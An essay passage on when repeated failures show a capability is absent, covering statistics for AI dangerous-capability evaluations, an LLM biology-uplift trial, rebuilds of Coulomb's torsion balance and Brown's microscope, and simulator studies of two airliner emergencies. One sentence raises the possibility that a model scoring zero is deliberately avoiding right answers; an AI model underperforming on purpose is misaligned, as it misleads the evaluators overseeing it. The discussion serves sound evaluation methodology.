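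Harmless answers are weaker evidence against the higher rate when the behaviour is rarer. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 harmless answers multiply the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, whereas one harmful answer among the 520 multiplies them by 1.54. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half that, even 100,000 harmless answers wouldn't halve the odds. Kaur concludes that developers need another kind of evidence for very rare harms, because adding more prompts won't be enough.

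### A formal test for absence

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a model lacks a capability as a one-sided statistical test. The tester chooses a threshold success rate in advance and starts by assuming that the model's true rate is at least that high. The tester may conclude that the rate is below the threshold only if the model succeeds so rarely that this assumption becomes very implausible.

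If a tester accepts a 5% risk of error, 59 failures in 59 trials are enough to support the claim that a model's success rate is below 5%. So are 92 failures in 93 trials, or 122 in 124. The tester can therefore see a success and still support that claim, but not the claim that the model can't do the task.

A test also needs power, which here means a good chance of reaching the conclusion when it is true. If the real rate is 1%, a model has only a 55% chance of failing all 59 trials, so a tester who allows no successes will often fail to clear a model that should be cleared. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate power for different numbers of trials. They also propose a sequential version of the test. After each trial, the tester compares how well two hypotheses about the rate explain the results, and stops once the difference passes a preset limit. When the capability is absent, this version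 takes up to 40% fewer trials on average for the same guarantee.

Testers who examine many capabilities at once need to correct for the added risk of error. If a model has 20 dangerous capabilities, each at exactly the threshold success rate, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of error on each, the tester has roughly a 64% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The simplest correction divides the accepted risk for each capability by 20. If the threshold is a 5% success rate, the tester then needs 117 consecutive failures per capability instead of 59.

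Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. Those findings may still be true, but 20 failures, for example, are compatible with a success rate of up to 14%, and a policy may require a far lower rate.

The guarantees hold only if the trials are independent, and in AI tests they often aren't. Suppose a tester gives a model ten problems and runs each ten times. If the model fails a problem for the same reason every time, the hundred failures provide little more evidence than ten would, and the upper limit is close to 26%, not 3%. The problems may also be a poor sample of the tasks that matter. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole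 family of tasks. They find that when the family covers several environments, the number of tests needed depends on a measure of the spread among them.

### What more attempts cannot repair

Dependence between trials weakens the evidence most when a flaw in the set-up, such as a missing tool or a faulty grader, makes every attempt fail.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is capable and, independently, a 30% chance that the set-up blocks success completely. There is then a 15% chance that the model is capable but blocked, and a 50% chance that it is incapable. Every attempt fails in both cases. Repeated failures eventually rule out the remaining possibility, that the model is capable and not blocked. The probability that the model is capable therefore falls to 15/65, or about 23%, and no lower, however many attempts fail.

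The table shows how this happens for a test that has a sensitivity of 20% on each attempt when nothing blocks it.

| Failures in a row | Probability of capability if the set-up certainly works | Probability of capability if there is a 30% chance of a block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 46% |
| 10 | 10% | 27% |
| 20 | 1% | 24% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 23% |

The probability that the set-up blocks success has also risen, from 30% to 46%, because of the failures. Anthropic's advice to suspect the task after a hundred failures in a hundred trials therefore makes sense even for a task that looked sound at first.

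*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses a similar problem in police line-ups. It assumes a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty before any witness sees him. In a fair line-up, about half of witnesses fail to pick out a guilty suspect. But 1% of line-ups are biased by something that draws attention to the suspect, and in these each witness has a 90% chance of choosing him whether he is guilty or not. Under these assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses can make it 95% likely that he is guilty. Beyond a certain point, more agreement makes guilt less likely, because so many unreliable witnesses would hardly ever agree in a fair line-up. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

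Too many failures can weaken the evidence that a capability is absent in the same way, if a performer without it would sometimes succeed by luck. A model that guesses at random on 20 questions with four options each has only a 0.3% chance of getting them all wrong. A tester who sees a score of zero should therefore look for a mistake in the answer key, or a reason the model might be avoiding the right answers, before concluding that the model lacks knowledge of the subject. A score of five out of 20 would be much better evidence of that.

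### Testing the test

The natural way to check whether the set-up caused a failure is to run a positive control, which is the same test given to a performer known to have the capability. If that performer also fails, the original failure is not evidence about the model. If it succeeds, the set-up doesn't block everyone, though it may still block the model.

One successful control can be more informative than thousands of further failures. Suppose 25 percentage points of the 30% chance of a block come from faults that would stop any performer, and 5 come from faults that would stop only this model, such as an answer format it handles badly. A successful control rules out the first kind. After a long run of failures, the probability that the model is capable is then about 6%, compared with 23% without the control.

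Repeating the controls also turns sensitivity from a guess into an estimate. If a capable performer succeeds in 19 runs out of 20, the estimate is 95%, but with so few runs the real figure could be as low as 75%. Suppose a model was initially judged as likely to be capable as not. After one failure, the chance that it was capable would be 20% if sensitivity were 75%, compared with about 5% if sensitivity were 95%. The vulture researchers estimated their detection rate in much the same way, using territories they knew were occupied.

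A control can make a test look more sensitive than it is. Surveyors may know about some vulture territories because the birds there are unusually easy to see, in which case the same number of visits would miss more birds elsewhere. Similarly, if an AI tester's control is a very strong model that succeeds every time, the test can detect great skill, but a model with just enough skill might still fail. If a person solves the task at an ordinary computer, that shows the task is solvable but doesn't check the harness through which the model has to work. The most informative control is only slightly better than the claim would allow and works through the same equipment as the performer being tested.

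### A null result that leaves the question open

When researchers compare two groups, the equivalent of a failure is a null result, in which the difference between the groups isn't statistically significant. Halsey (2025) points out in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a conventional significance test can only count against the hypothesis of no effect. A null result therefore doesn't show that there was no difference, though people often read it that way. The paper recommends other methods for showing that an effect is absent.

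One such method is the equivalence test. The researcher decides how small an effect would have to be to make no practical difference, and claims absence only if the data exclude anything larger. *Replication of null results* applied this test to 15 null results that a large cancer-biology project had tried to reproduce. The project had counted 11 of them as successfully reproduced because both the original and the repeat were non-significant. Only 4 of the 15 passed the equivalence test, even with a generous definition of a negligible effect. The paper also used a separate criterion, that the original and the repeat each favour "no effect" by a factor of more than three, and only one of the 15 met it.

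A medical trial can have a negative result even when its data make a benefit likely. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* re-examined 130 trials with negative results. The trials had reported 113 outcomes as ratios, all non-significant, and for 23 of these the treatment had a better than 90% probability of being superior.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial of AI assistance, raises the same problem. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work without guidance for eight weeks on tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure was how many completed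 all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These results don't show that the models were no help, because the 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

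The trial had too few successes to support a stronger conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, but both groups did far worse. They calculate that the trial's sensitivity to a doubling of the odds of success, meaning its chance of detecting one, was only about 36%. Someone who initially thought a doubling and no effect equally likely, and learned only that the result was non-significant, should still give the doubling a probability of about 40%. The actual results slightly favored the group without the models, which is a little more evidence against a doubling, but not enough to settle the question.

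Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks to get more information from the few successes. Their analysis suggests that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On cell culture alone, 69% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance.

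The researchers conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. That fairly describes what happened in the trial, but the main result can't exclude a substantial effect. It is compatible with a ratio of 2.62, which would mean 17% of novices finishing, up from 6.6%. A more sensitive measure points towards some benefit. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, they found that for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with language models had reached that step. This analysis was exploratory, so it is only suggestive, but a count of people who finished all three core tasks could not detect such partial progress.

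## Rebuilding historical experiments

When the performer is long dead, a doubter can only rebuild the equipment from its description and try the feat again. That changes the performer, the equipment and much of the background knowledge at once. Coulomb's measurement of electrical repulsion illustrates the difficulty. Between about 1990 and 2008, researchers in three places rebuilt his balance, and they disagree about whether he read his published figures off it.

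### Coulomb's three readings

Coulomb presented his torsion balance to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in June 1785. He claimed that it measured electric force "with the greatest precision", however weak the charge.

In Coulomb's apparatus, a silver wire about as thin as a human hair hung down a glass tube into a glass cylinder 32 cm wide. The wire carried a light horizontal needle, made of a silk thread or reed stiffened with sealing wax, with a small ball of pith (the spongy tissue inside plant stems) at one end. Coulomb fixed a second pith ball in place so that it touched the first, then touched them with a charged pinhead. Both balls took on the same kind of charge, and the hanging ball swung away until the wire's resistance to twisting balanced the repulsion.

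Coulomb could twist the wire further and force the balls closer together by turning a knob at the top of the tube. He already knew that a wire's resistance to twisting is proportional to the angle of twist, so he could express the force as an angle by adding the knob's setting to the separation of the balls, also measured in degrees.

Coulomb published three readings. The balls stood 36 degrees apart with the knob at 0, 18 degrees apart at 126, and 8.5 degrees apart at 567. The total twist was therefore 36, then 144, then 575.5 degrees. Halving the distance quadrupled the force, and roughly halving it again quadrupled the force again. He concluded that repulsion weakens with the square of the distance.

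If the force is proportional to 1/dⁿ, where d is the distance, any two readings give an estimate of the exponent n:

n = ln(T₂/T₁) / ln(d₁/d₂)

Here T is the total twist, and the separation in degrees stands in for the distance. Coulomb's first two readings give an exponent of exactly 2, and his last two give 1.85. Martínez (2006), in *Replication of Coulomb's Torsion Balance Experiment*, uses a more exact formula that accounts for the straight-line distance between the balls, and gets an average of 1.91.

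The table uses the simpler formula to show where the balls would have stopped under different exponents, if they started 36 degrees apart and lost no charge. The two lower exponents are values that people later obtained from rebuilt balances.

| | Separation at 126 | Separation at 567 |
|---|---|---|
| Coulomb's report | 18 | 8.5 |
| Exponent 2 | 18 | 9 |
| Exponent 1.8 | 16.7 | 7.7 |
| Exponent 1.28 | 12.6 | 4.2 |

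Coulomb named no witnesses and published no other readings from this experiment. He said that it was easy to repeat, but others found it hard. In 1818 Georg Friedrich Parrot got results that were off by more than 12%, and blamed his apparatus and his own lack of skill. Ludwig Friedrich Kämtz got an exponent of about 1.2 in 1823, but later admitted that his balance was too small. Martínez found no record of anyone getting data like Coulomb's in the two centuries after the experiment.

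### A balance that needed a cage

Peter Heering, at the University of Oldenburg, published the first modern attempt in 1992. His group specialised in rebuilding historical experiments, and at the time this was the only one whose results they had failed to reproduce, so a general lack of skill is unlikely to explain the failure.

According to Martínez, Heering kept every dimension within 10% of Coulomb's, but he used copper wire instead of silver, soldered it where Coulomb had clamped it, and made the needle from PVC. Once all the parts were in place, he still needed six months of daily work before he could take meaningful measurements.

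The balance behaved in ways that Coulomb had never mentioned. When Heering charged the balls, the hanging one swung out to about 95 degrees, came back, stuck to the fixed ball for half a minute and only then moved away. It also kept wandering by two or three degrees. In most runs, the exponent in the force law seemed to change during the run. Martínez calculates an average exponent of 1.28 for one series of twelve readings, far from the 2 of an inverse square law.

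Heering traced most of the trouble to static charge on the experimenter's own body. His results improved when he surrounded the balance with a Faraday cage, a wire mesh that blocks the influence of outside charges. Two of his series inside the cage give average exponents of 1.73 and 1.64. Martínez attributes most of the remaining shortfall to charge leaking away during long runs.

With the cage up, the balance came close to the expected law, so the earlier failures can't have been due only to the copper wire or the PVC needle. More runs without the cage would have added little, since the same disturbance would have spoiled all of them.

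Coulomb doesn't mention a cage, and the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, points out that the device was invented half a century after his experiment. Heering concluded that Coulomb had not obtained his published data by measurement and had probably relied more on theory. He also thought Coulomb had acknowledged the needle's wandering by warning that its natural position was uncertain by two or three degrees.

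That conclusion holds only if Coulomb's balance had the same problem as Heering's. The historian John Heilbron put it more carefully, saying that Coulomb either faked his numbers or got them under conditions materially different from those he reported. Coulomb understood the danger. In 1782 he advised the director of the Paris Observatory on how to keep observers' static charge from disturbing a delicate compass. He may have taken some precaution in 1785 without mentioning it. Historians have suggested that he read the scale through a small telescope from a distance, or that his wig and silk shirt affected the charge on his body. These suggestions would explain the difference, but they need to be tested before they can count in Coulomb's favor.

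### Silver wire and a plastic needle

Alberto Martínez rebuilt Coulomb's balance at the California Institute of Technology in 2005. After months of using other wires, he got silver wire that was 99.99% pure, though somewhat thicker than Coulomb's, and clamped it at both ends as Coulomb had. He polished bare pith into balls. He made needles from waxed thread, but one sagged and another reacted to the charge on the balls. He did not have enough time to varnish that needle, so he used one made from melted plastic.

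With this set-up he made 18 runs in four days and reported them all. In one, the balls happened to settle 36 degrees apart, so he turned the knob to Coulomb's settings. The balls stopped 19.5 degrees apart and then 8.5, so five of the six numbers matched Coulomb's. Even without a cage, the ball hardly wandered when someone stood 10 cm from the glass.

The average exponent was 2.055, but single runs ranged from 1.68 to 2.71. The last run's printed readings are identical to the ninth's, which looks like a copying mistake, but leaving out the last run barely changes the average. Martínez suspected that the highest values came from overstretching the wire, since a wire that has lost some of its springiness makes the exponent look too large. He fitted a new wire and twisted it less, and the next three runs averaged 2.003.

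He also read Coulomb's warning differently. He thought Coulomb meant a needle that did not return exactly to zero after a large twist, which also happened at Caltech, rather than a needle that wandered.

Martínez concluded that Coulomb did get his numbers from experiment, and that they were "almost certainly typical". His runs support the first claim better than the second. They show that a balance much like Coulomb's can produce such numbers without a cage, which undermines Heering's main reason for thinking that Coulomb's account couldn't be literal. But Coulomb's exponent stays fairly constant from one reading to the next, while in the run that matched five of Coulomb's six numbers, it fell from 2.26 to 1.65. Only three of the 18 runs gave an exponent that was both within 0.15 of 2 and at least as steady as Coulomb's. Martínez thinks Coulomb probably picked a set that showed the quadrupling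 nicely, and results picked that way tend to be better than typical.

### The wax needle

Three researchers at the University of Pittsburgh, Paolo Palmieri, Elay Shech and Eric Hatleback, were dissatisfied with the plastic needle. In 2008 they borrowed glass parts identical to those Martínez had used and set out to make a needle from real sealing wax, which is mostly shellac, a resin that insects secrete. Palmieri recalls in *Experimental history* that learning to make one took them almost the whole year.

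With a plastic needle they reproduced Martínez's results. With the wax needle, which was closer to Coulomb's, the highest exponent they reached was about 1.8. Palmieri then simulated the balance on a computer and found that further changes to the materials were unlikely to raise the exponent much, though he warns that the model is very imperfect. He leaves open whether Coulomb performed the experiment as described, and suggests that Coulomb may have done it and then adjusted the numbers to fit an ideal case.

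In *The Material Intricacies of Coulomb's 1785 Electric Torsion Balance Experiment*, Shech and Hatleback (2014) say that it has so far proved impossible to obtain Coulomb's results, and that those results are most likely atypical.

This failure is much better evidence than Heering's, because the plastic needle served as a positive control. The same people got an exponent near 2 with that needle and the same glass, so the difference probably lay in the needle. The failure also weakens one of Martínez's arguments. His results came closest to Coulomb's when his materials did, and he thought this too neat to be a coincidence. At Pittsburgh, a more faithful needle moved the results further from Coulomb's.

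Still, if the exponent were 1.8, Coulomb should have read 16.7 and 7.7 degrees, only about a degree less than the 18 and 8.5 he reported. Martínez's own readings varied by more than a degree when he tried the same knob setting three times.

Shech and Hatleback also found that the experiment deteriorates quickly when its parameters change slightly. If so, an imperfect copy would probably fail even if the original had worked. Nobody knows what kind of shellac Coulomb used, and Palmieri says that the kind matters because it affects how well the needle insulates. The Pittsburgh results are a good reason to think that Coulomb's three readings were better than he usually got, but a much weaker reason to think that he invented them.

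### Evidence that does not depend on a rebuild

Coulomb went on using torsion balances for years, and some of his later measurements can be checked without building anything. He measured how electric charge divides between metal spheres in contact, and how densely it gathers on different parts of their surfaces. Nobody could calculate these quantities accurately until Siméon Denis Poisson worked out the mathematics in 1811, after Coulomb's death. Poisson's calculations differed from Coulomb's measurements by less than 3.3%, according to Martínez.

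A dishonest experimenter can adjust his figures to fit a law he already believes. In 1785 the inverse square law was an obvious candidate, because gravity obeys one. But Coulomb could not have adjusted his later figures to fit calculations that didn't yet exist. *Coulomb's Memoirs on Torsion, Electricity, and Magnetism Translated into English* (Assis and Bucciarelli, 2023) has a section on results that he could not have compared with any earlier theoretical prediction.

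Poisson's calculations are strong evidence that Coulomb had the general ability to measure electric force precisely with a torsion balance, but they don't show that he took the three readings of 1785. In that year's memoir he admitted that his balance had defects he meant to correct, so he may have later become better at using it or built a better one.

The American Physical Society's article *June 1785* describes a second method Coulomb used to test the inverse square law, which he called "absolutely different from the first". He timed the swings of a charged needle near a larger charged body. If the law holds, each swing should take twice as long at twice the distance. This method doesn't require holding a needle still against a twisted wire, so it wouldn't share all the faults of the first balance. But the results are evidence only if Coulomb reported them honestly, and people doubted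 the first experiment partly because they doubted his honesty.

Coulomb's three readings could be genuine and still not be enough to establish his law, even if the law is true. According to *Charles Augustin Coulomb and the fundamental law of electrostatics*, he gave no reliable measurements of how the force varies with distance. This criticism concerns his evidence for the law, and it would stand even if we could confirm that he took the readings.

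### Robert Brown's microscope

The Scottish botanist Robert Brown reported in 1827 that tiny particles from pollen jiggled continuously in water. Physicists now call this Brownian motion and explain that water molecules cause it by hitting the particles. In 1991 D. H. Deutsch questioned whether Brown's microscope was powerful enough to show it, and argued that he had probably seen something else. Currents in the water, for example, can also make particles move.

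At least some of the original equipment survives in this case. Ford (1992), in *Brownian Movement in Clarkia Pollen*, describes borrowing one of Brown's microscopes from the Linnean Society of London and mounting its lens on a modern stand with a video camera. Ford used pollen from *Clarkia pulchella*, the species Brown had started with, and, like Brown, collected it in June from unopened anthers. The lens clearly showed particles about two thousandths of a millimetre across in ceaseless motion. Ford argued that currents and evaporation could not explain movement inside a closed pollen grain.

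Pearle, Bart and colleagues (2010), in *What Brown saw and you can too*, doubt that Ford used the right lens. Ford's lens magnifies about 170 times. Brown gave his lens's focal length as 1/32 of an inch, which implies a magnification of about 320, and he estimated it at 370. A stronger lens should be enough if a weaker one is, so if Ford did use the wrong lens, that seems to help his case.

There are two complications. Brown wrote in his notes from June 1827 that he could see the motion only with the lens that magnified 370 times. Ford watched a video image, which can make a small movement easier to see than it is directly through the lens, though it can't add detail that the lens doesn't resolve. Ford also reported motion inside the grains, but Pearle and colleagues say that the particles in *Clarkia* pollen seem too tightly packed to move there, and that Brown first saw them moving in water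 after they had left the grain.

They answered Deutsch more directly with their own work. They grew the plant, built a single-lens microscope similar to Brown's, and watched the particles spill out and begin to jiggle. They also calculated what Brown should have been able to see. At a magnification of 370, the eye can just detect a movement of about 0.2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). A particle with a radius of 2 micrometres visibly moves, by about 0.37 micrometres in a second on average. A whole pollen grain, with a radius of about 50 micrometres, moves only 0.07 micrometres in the same time. Brown reported motion in the particles and not in the grains, as the calculation predicts, and he had no theory from which he could have derived that result.

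According to APS, most scientists now accept that Brown saw Brownian motion. This dispute was easier to settle than the one about Coulomb, whose needle nobody has, because it was mostly about one property of one lens, and Brown had written down the lens's focal length.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the name "tacit knowledge" to what people know how to do but can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. A written description of an experiment leaves out this knowledge, along with things the writer could have explained but didn't think worth mentioning.

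In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of carbon dioxide laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had developed it, and the design was in print. Collins found no group that had built a working laser from the publications alone. Every group that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had one, and some groups failed despite such contact. One physicist who had built a working laser had trouble when he tried to copy it.

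Some of the missing knowledge was ordinary. For example, certain electrical leads had to be short, which the builders didn't realise at first. People who copied the layout of a working laser got short leads without knowing why they needed them, while someone working from a circuit diagram could easily make them too long. The people with working lasers couldn't warn others about this because they hadn't noticed it themselves.

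The rebuilders of Coulomb's balance had no working model to visit. They had to discover for themselves how to coat a thread evenly in hot wax and how to tell when a wire was damaged and needed replacing. Martínez finally managed the coating by sliding a metal bead along the thread. Coulomb, by contrast, had been hanging needles from threads and wires since the 1770s. People who sold copies of his balance also expected buyers to need skill. The Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, notes that the sellers called for "requisite precautions" without saying what these were.

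When a feat depends on tacit knowledge, early failures to reproduce it are poor evidence that the capability was absent. If every group needs outside help or months of practice, a group that stops after six weeks has mostly learned that it hasn't yet acquired the skill. But people defending a false claim can also blame failed attempts on a lack of skill.

### The experimenters' regress

The laser builders could at least tell when they had succeeded. A working TEA laser can vaporise concrete, so if a laser didn't, its builder knew something was wrong with it and kept trying.

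Collins contrasted this with a dispute over gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that massive bodies produce when they accelerate. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium bars, but other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. Nobody could tell whether Weber's detectors or the others were faulty without knowing whether waves that strong existed, which the detectors were supposed to settle. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress, because scientists judge whether an experiment was done competently by whether it gives the right result, yet they need a competent experiment to learn what that result is. He argued that scientists end such disputes partly by social means, such as judging who can be trusted, because experiments alone can't settle them.

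The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied in 1994, in "How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress", that scientists had broken the circle in this case without needing to know beforehand whether gravitational waves had arrived. Weber's critics had calibrated their detectors by feeding in pulses of known energy and checking that the detectors picked them up. Their method of analysis found these pulses far more reliably than Weber's did. They also tried his method on their own data and still found no waves. Weber had reported that his detector and another laboratory's responded at the same moments, but because of a mistake about time zones, the two recordings were actually hours apart.

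Collins answered that an artificial pulse is a fair test only if a real wave would affect the bar in the same way, and Weber could deny that it would. Collins was right, but Weber's defender then has much more to explain. He has to propose a kind of wave that detectors sensitive to known pulses would miss but a less sensitive analysis would pick up, and he needs another explanation for the time-zone mistake. Calibration can therefore make the defence far less believable, even though it can't force a determined defender to give up.

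Nobody doubts Coulomb's law any more, so rebuilders know that a good balance should give an exponent near 2. But they are trying to find out what Coulomb's own balance would have shown, and on that question the reasoning is still circular. If a copy gives an exponent of 2, people are inclined to call it faithful, and if it gives 1.8, they start to question materials such as the shellac. Martínez ran hundreds of trials with other materials and methods before he found the set-up that gave him Coulomb's numbers, and he knew throughout what numbers he hoped to see.

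Several of the checks avoid this problem, because a balance can pass or fail them whatever the exponent turns out to be:

- To measure how much charge had leaked away, Martínez turned the knob back to 0 at the end of a run. In the run that most resembled Coulomb's, the balls came to rest at 35.5 degrees, having started at 36.
- He turned the knob with no charge on the balls, to see how closely the needle followed. In one sequence it was out by 2.8 degrees on average.
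- Someone can walk up to the balance and see whether the needle moves. It moved at Oldenburg but not at Caltech.
- The law of torsion can be tested without any electricity. Coulomb did this in 1784, in experiments that Heering (2006), in *Regular Twists*, also rebuilt.

Heering's balance failed the third check until he put up the cage, so his early exponents are weak evidence of how an undisturbed balance behaves. After Martínez's heaviest twist, the uncharged ball stopped 7 degrees short of zero, which was a sign of a damaged wire independently of the high exponents that followed. So Franklin is largely right about this case. But the checks can't settle how well Coulomb's own needle insulated or how much it weighed, and the disagreement between Martínez and the Pittsburgh group now depends mostly on those questions. Going further requires evidence from outside the experiment, such as Poisson's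 calculations.

### Possible and actual

A successful rebuild shows that someone could have performed a feat with equipment like the original, but not that anyone did. Martínez's 18 runs would have given the same results even if Coulomb had made up his three readings.

A successful reproduction can still make a report much more believable if the only reason to doubt it was that the feat seemed impossible. The historian Alexandre Koyré thought that Galileo had merely imagined many of his experiments, including the timing of balls rolling down a slope. In 1961 Thomas Settle set up a similar slope, timed the balls with a water clock as Galileo said he had, and found the measurements plausible. Palmieri thinks this answered Koyré's doubt. It certainly refuted the argument that Galileo could not have made the measurements with the means he had, and without that argument there is no obvious reason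 to reject his word.

Galileo wrongly claimed that a pendulum takes the same time over a wide swing as over a narrow one, and some historians inferred from this that he either hadn't done the experiment or had done it badly. Palmieri rebuilt the experiment with two small lead balls on hemp strings nearly eight feet long. He couldn't make the strings equal by eye, so he adjusted them until the two pendulums stayed in step for five minutes. Under some conditions they then appeared to behave as Galileo had said, partly because air resistance quickly reduces the wide swings. Galileo could therefore have honestly reported what he saw, even though his claim is false. Nobody could have assessed that possibility by checking the claim against modern physics.

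To tell whether Coulomb actually took his readings, we need to find details that an invented set would be unlikely to contain. His knob settings don't help, because he seems to have calculated them in advance. If the balls start 36 degrees apart, an inverse square law predicts separations of 18 and 9 degrees at settings of exactly 126 and 567. Someone testing the law would choose those settings, and so would someone inventing a result. Only the last separation, which he gave as 8.5 degrees instead of 9, departs from the prediction. It may be a real reading, but a careful forger might also have added a small discrepancy. Laboratory notes in which Coulomb recorded some less tidy runs would be better evidence than another rebuilt balance.

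## Testing other people, and testing the same person again

Coulomb can't repeat his measurements, but many disputed feats are recent enough for better tests. Investigators can ask the original performer to repeat the feat, or put people with similar skills in the same situation. These substitutes may differ from the original performer in skill, practice, or advance knowledge of what will happen. Such differences have misled people about two famous aircraft emergencies, in opposite directions.

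### Flight 232 and what counts as a landing

On 19 July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart at 37,000 feet, and the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The pilots could no longer move the surfaces that steer an aircraft, so they had only the throttles of the two remaining engines, one on each wing. More power on one side turned the aircraft, and more power on both sides raised the nose. Captain Al Haynes, his crew and Dennis Fitch, an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger, got the aircraft to the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. The right wing hit the ground first, and the aircraft broke up and burned. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

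The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) describes a simulator study of whether DC-10 crews could learn to land safely without hydraulics. Investigators programmed a simulator with the damaged aircraft's behaviour, checked it against the flight recorder, and asked airline captains, training pilots and test pilots to fly the emergency. This differs from the account people often give, which is that test pilots later flew the same emergency in simulators and none managed a survivable landing.

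The pilots could control speed, touchdown point, direction or rate of descent one at a time, but controlling them all at once was virtually impossible. The investigators called landing at a chosen point and speed "a highly random event" and decided that training wouldn't help. They didn't report how many runs the pilots made, or how many people would have survived any of them.

By the standard of a safe landing, Haynes and his crew failed too. Haynes (1991), in *The Crash of United Flight 232*, a talk at a NASA research centre, called "land" a rather loose term for what they had done. By his figures the aircraft touched down at 215 knots, when 140 is normal, and was sinking at 1,850 feet per minute, when 300 is about the most a pilot would want. The crash killed 112 people. (The NTSB counts 111, because under its rules a passenger who died 31 days later was a serious injury.)

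The simulator trials are therefore consistent with what happened at Sioux City. They don't show that another crew would have failed to save 184 people, because the investigators weren't testing that. Haynes also mentioned that later attempts had failed, but he took this as a sign of how lucky his crew had been.

The NTSB went further and concluded that the damaged aircraft, although flyable, "could not have been successfully landed on a runway". This implies that no crew could have done it, and the simulator trials alone can't support that claim. A highly random event sometimes turns out well, and we can't put an upper limit on how often without knowing how many simulator runs there were.

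The investigators also made an argument that does apply to every crew. An aircraft whose tail surfaces are stuck keeps returning to its trim speed, the speed at which its forces balance. If something disturbs it, it climbs and dives around that speed in a cycle that took about a minute on this flight. Pilots can damp the cycle only by changing the thrust at the right moments, and these changes could take 20 to 40 seconds to have their full effect. Anything that went wrong in the last 20 seconds was therefore almost impossible to correct.

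Haynes's account of the end of the flight fits this. About 300 feet up, the nose started down and the right wing began to drop. Fitch added power, but the left engine responded faster than the right, and within four seconds the bank had grown from 4 degrees to 20. Skill cannot remove a delay like that. A crew could still have been lucky enough to reach the runway at a good point in the cycle. There is strong evidence that nobody could have landed this aircraft reliably, but weaker evidence that nobody could have landed it at all.

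Later work at NASA helped identify the obstacle. Burcham, Fullerton and Gilyard studied several kinds of aircraft and found that landing them in simulators with hand-operated throttles was extremely difficult. When a computer translated the pilot's usual stick movements into throttle commands, pilots could land the simulated Boeing 720 and F-15. Burcham later reported three real landings in an MD-11, the successor to the DC-10, using computer-controlled thrust and none of the normal flight controls. According to Kolano, NASA concluded that every aircraft it examined could cruise on engine control alone but was very difficult to land with hand-operated throttles.

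Engine thrust can therefore provide enough control for a landing, at least in an undamaged aircraft. Unlike Flight 232, the MD-11 had no holes in its tail and didn't keep rolling to the right, so its landings don't show whether a computer would have saved that flight.

In November 2003, a missile hit a DHL Airbus A300 cargo aircraft soon after it took off from Baghdad, and all three hydraulic systems drained. FlightGlobal's *Story emerges of how DHL crew controlled stricken A300 to a landing* describes how the crew returned to the airfield and landed. The landing showed that a crew could land a large jet by hand on engine power alone, contrary to what someone might have concluded from Sioux City.

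The DHL crew had two advantages over the DC-10's crew. They had trimmed the aircraft for a steep, fairly slow climb, as AINonline's *DHL crew saves A300B4 after SAM hit takeoff* (2007) points out, whereas the DC-10's crew had no way to lower their trim speed for landing. They also knew what had happened to the DC-10, and their captain had reportedly just attended a seminar featuring Haynes. Haynes and the three men with him had nobody to learn from. He said that the four of them had 103 years of flying experience between them and had not spent one minute practising for such a failure, although some popular accounts say Fitch had rehearsed one in a simulator.

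### Flight 1549 and the pilots who knew

In January 2009 a US Airways Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived. People asked whether he could have returned to an airport, and this time many of the reproduction attempts succeeded.

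In its report on this accident, the NTSB describes 15 usable simulator runs in which pilots tried to reach a runway. They landed in 5 of 7 attempts on one LaGuardia runway, 2 of 6 on another, and 1 of 2 at Teterboro in New Jersey. CBS News reported that the aircraft would have "barely" made it back to LaGuardia if Sullenberger had turned at once, but that he would have had little or no time to assess the situation.

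The investigators had fully briefed the simulator pilots, who turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed. Sullenberger first had to find out what had happened and how much thrust he had left. He took the controls about 12 seconds after the bird strike, and about a minute after the strike he told air traffic control that they might end up in the Hudson. When the investigators allowed 35 seconds for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, the attempt to return failed.

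They tried this only once, and one failure is weak evidence. Two of the seven attempts on that runway had failed without a delay, so a failure after one wouldn't be surprising even if the delay made no difference. A rough calculation is better evidence that the delay mattered. According to the airline's checklist, an A320 without engines descends about 1,600 feet a minute and glides at most 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet. In 35 seconds it therefore loses about 930 feet, or more than two miles of gliding. The aircraft was already 4.5 miles from the nearest LaGuardia runway when it hit the birds, and was flying away from it. The calculation ignores the height that a pilot can briefly gain by giving up speed, but the lost distance explains why half a minute mattered so much.

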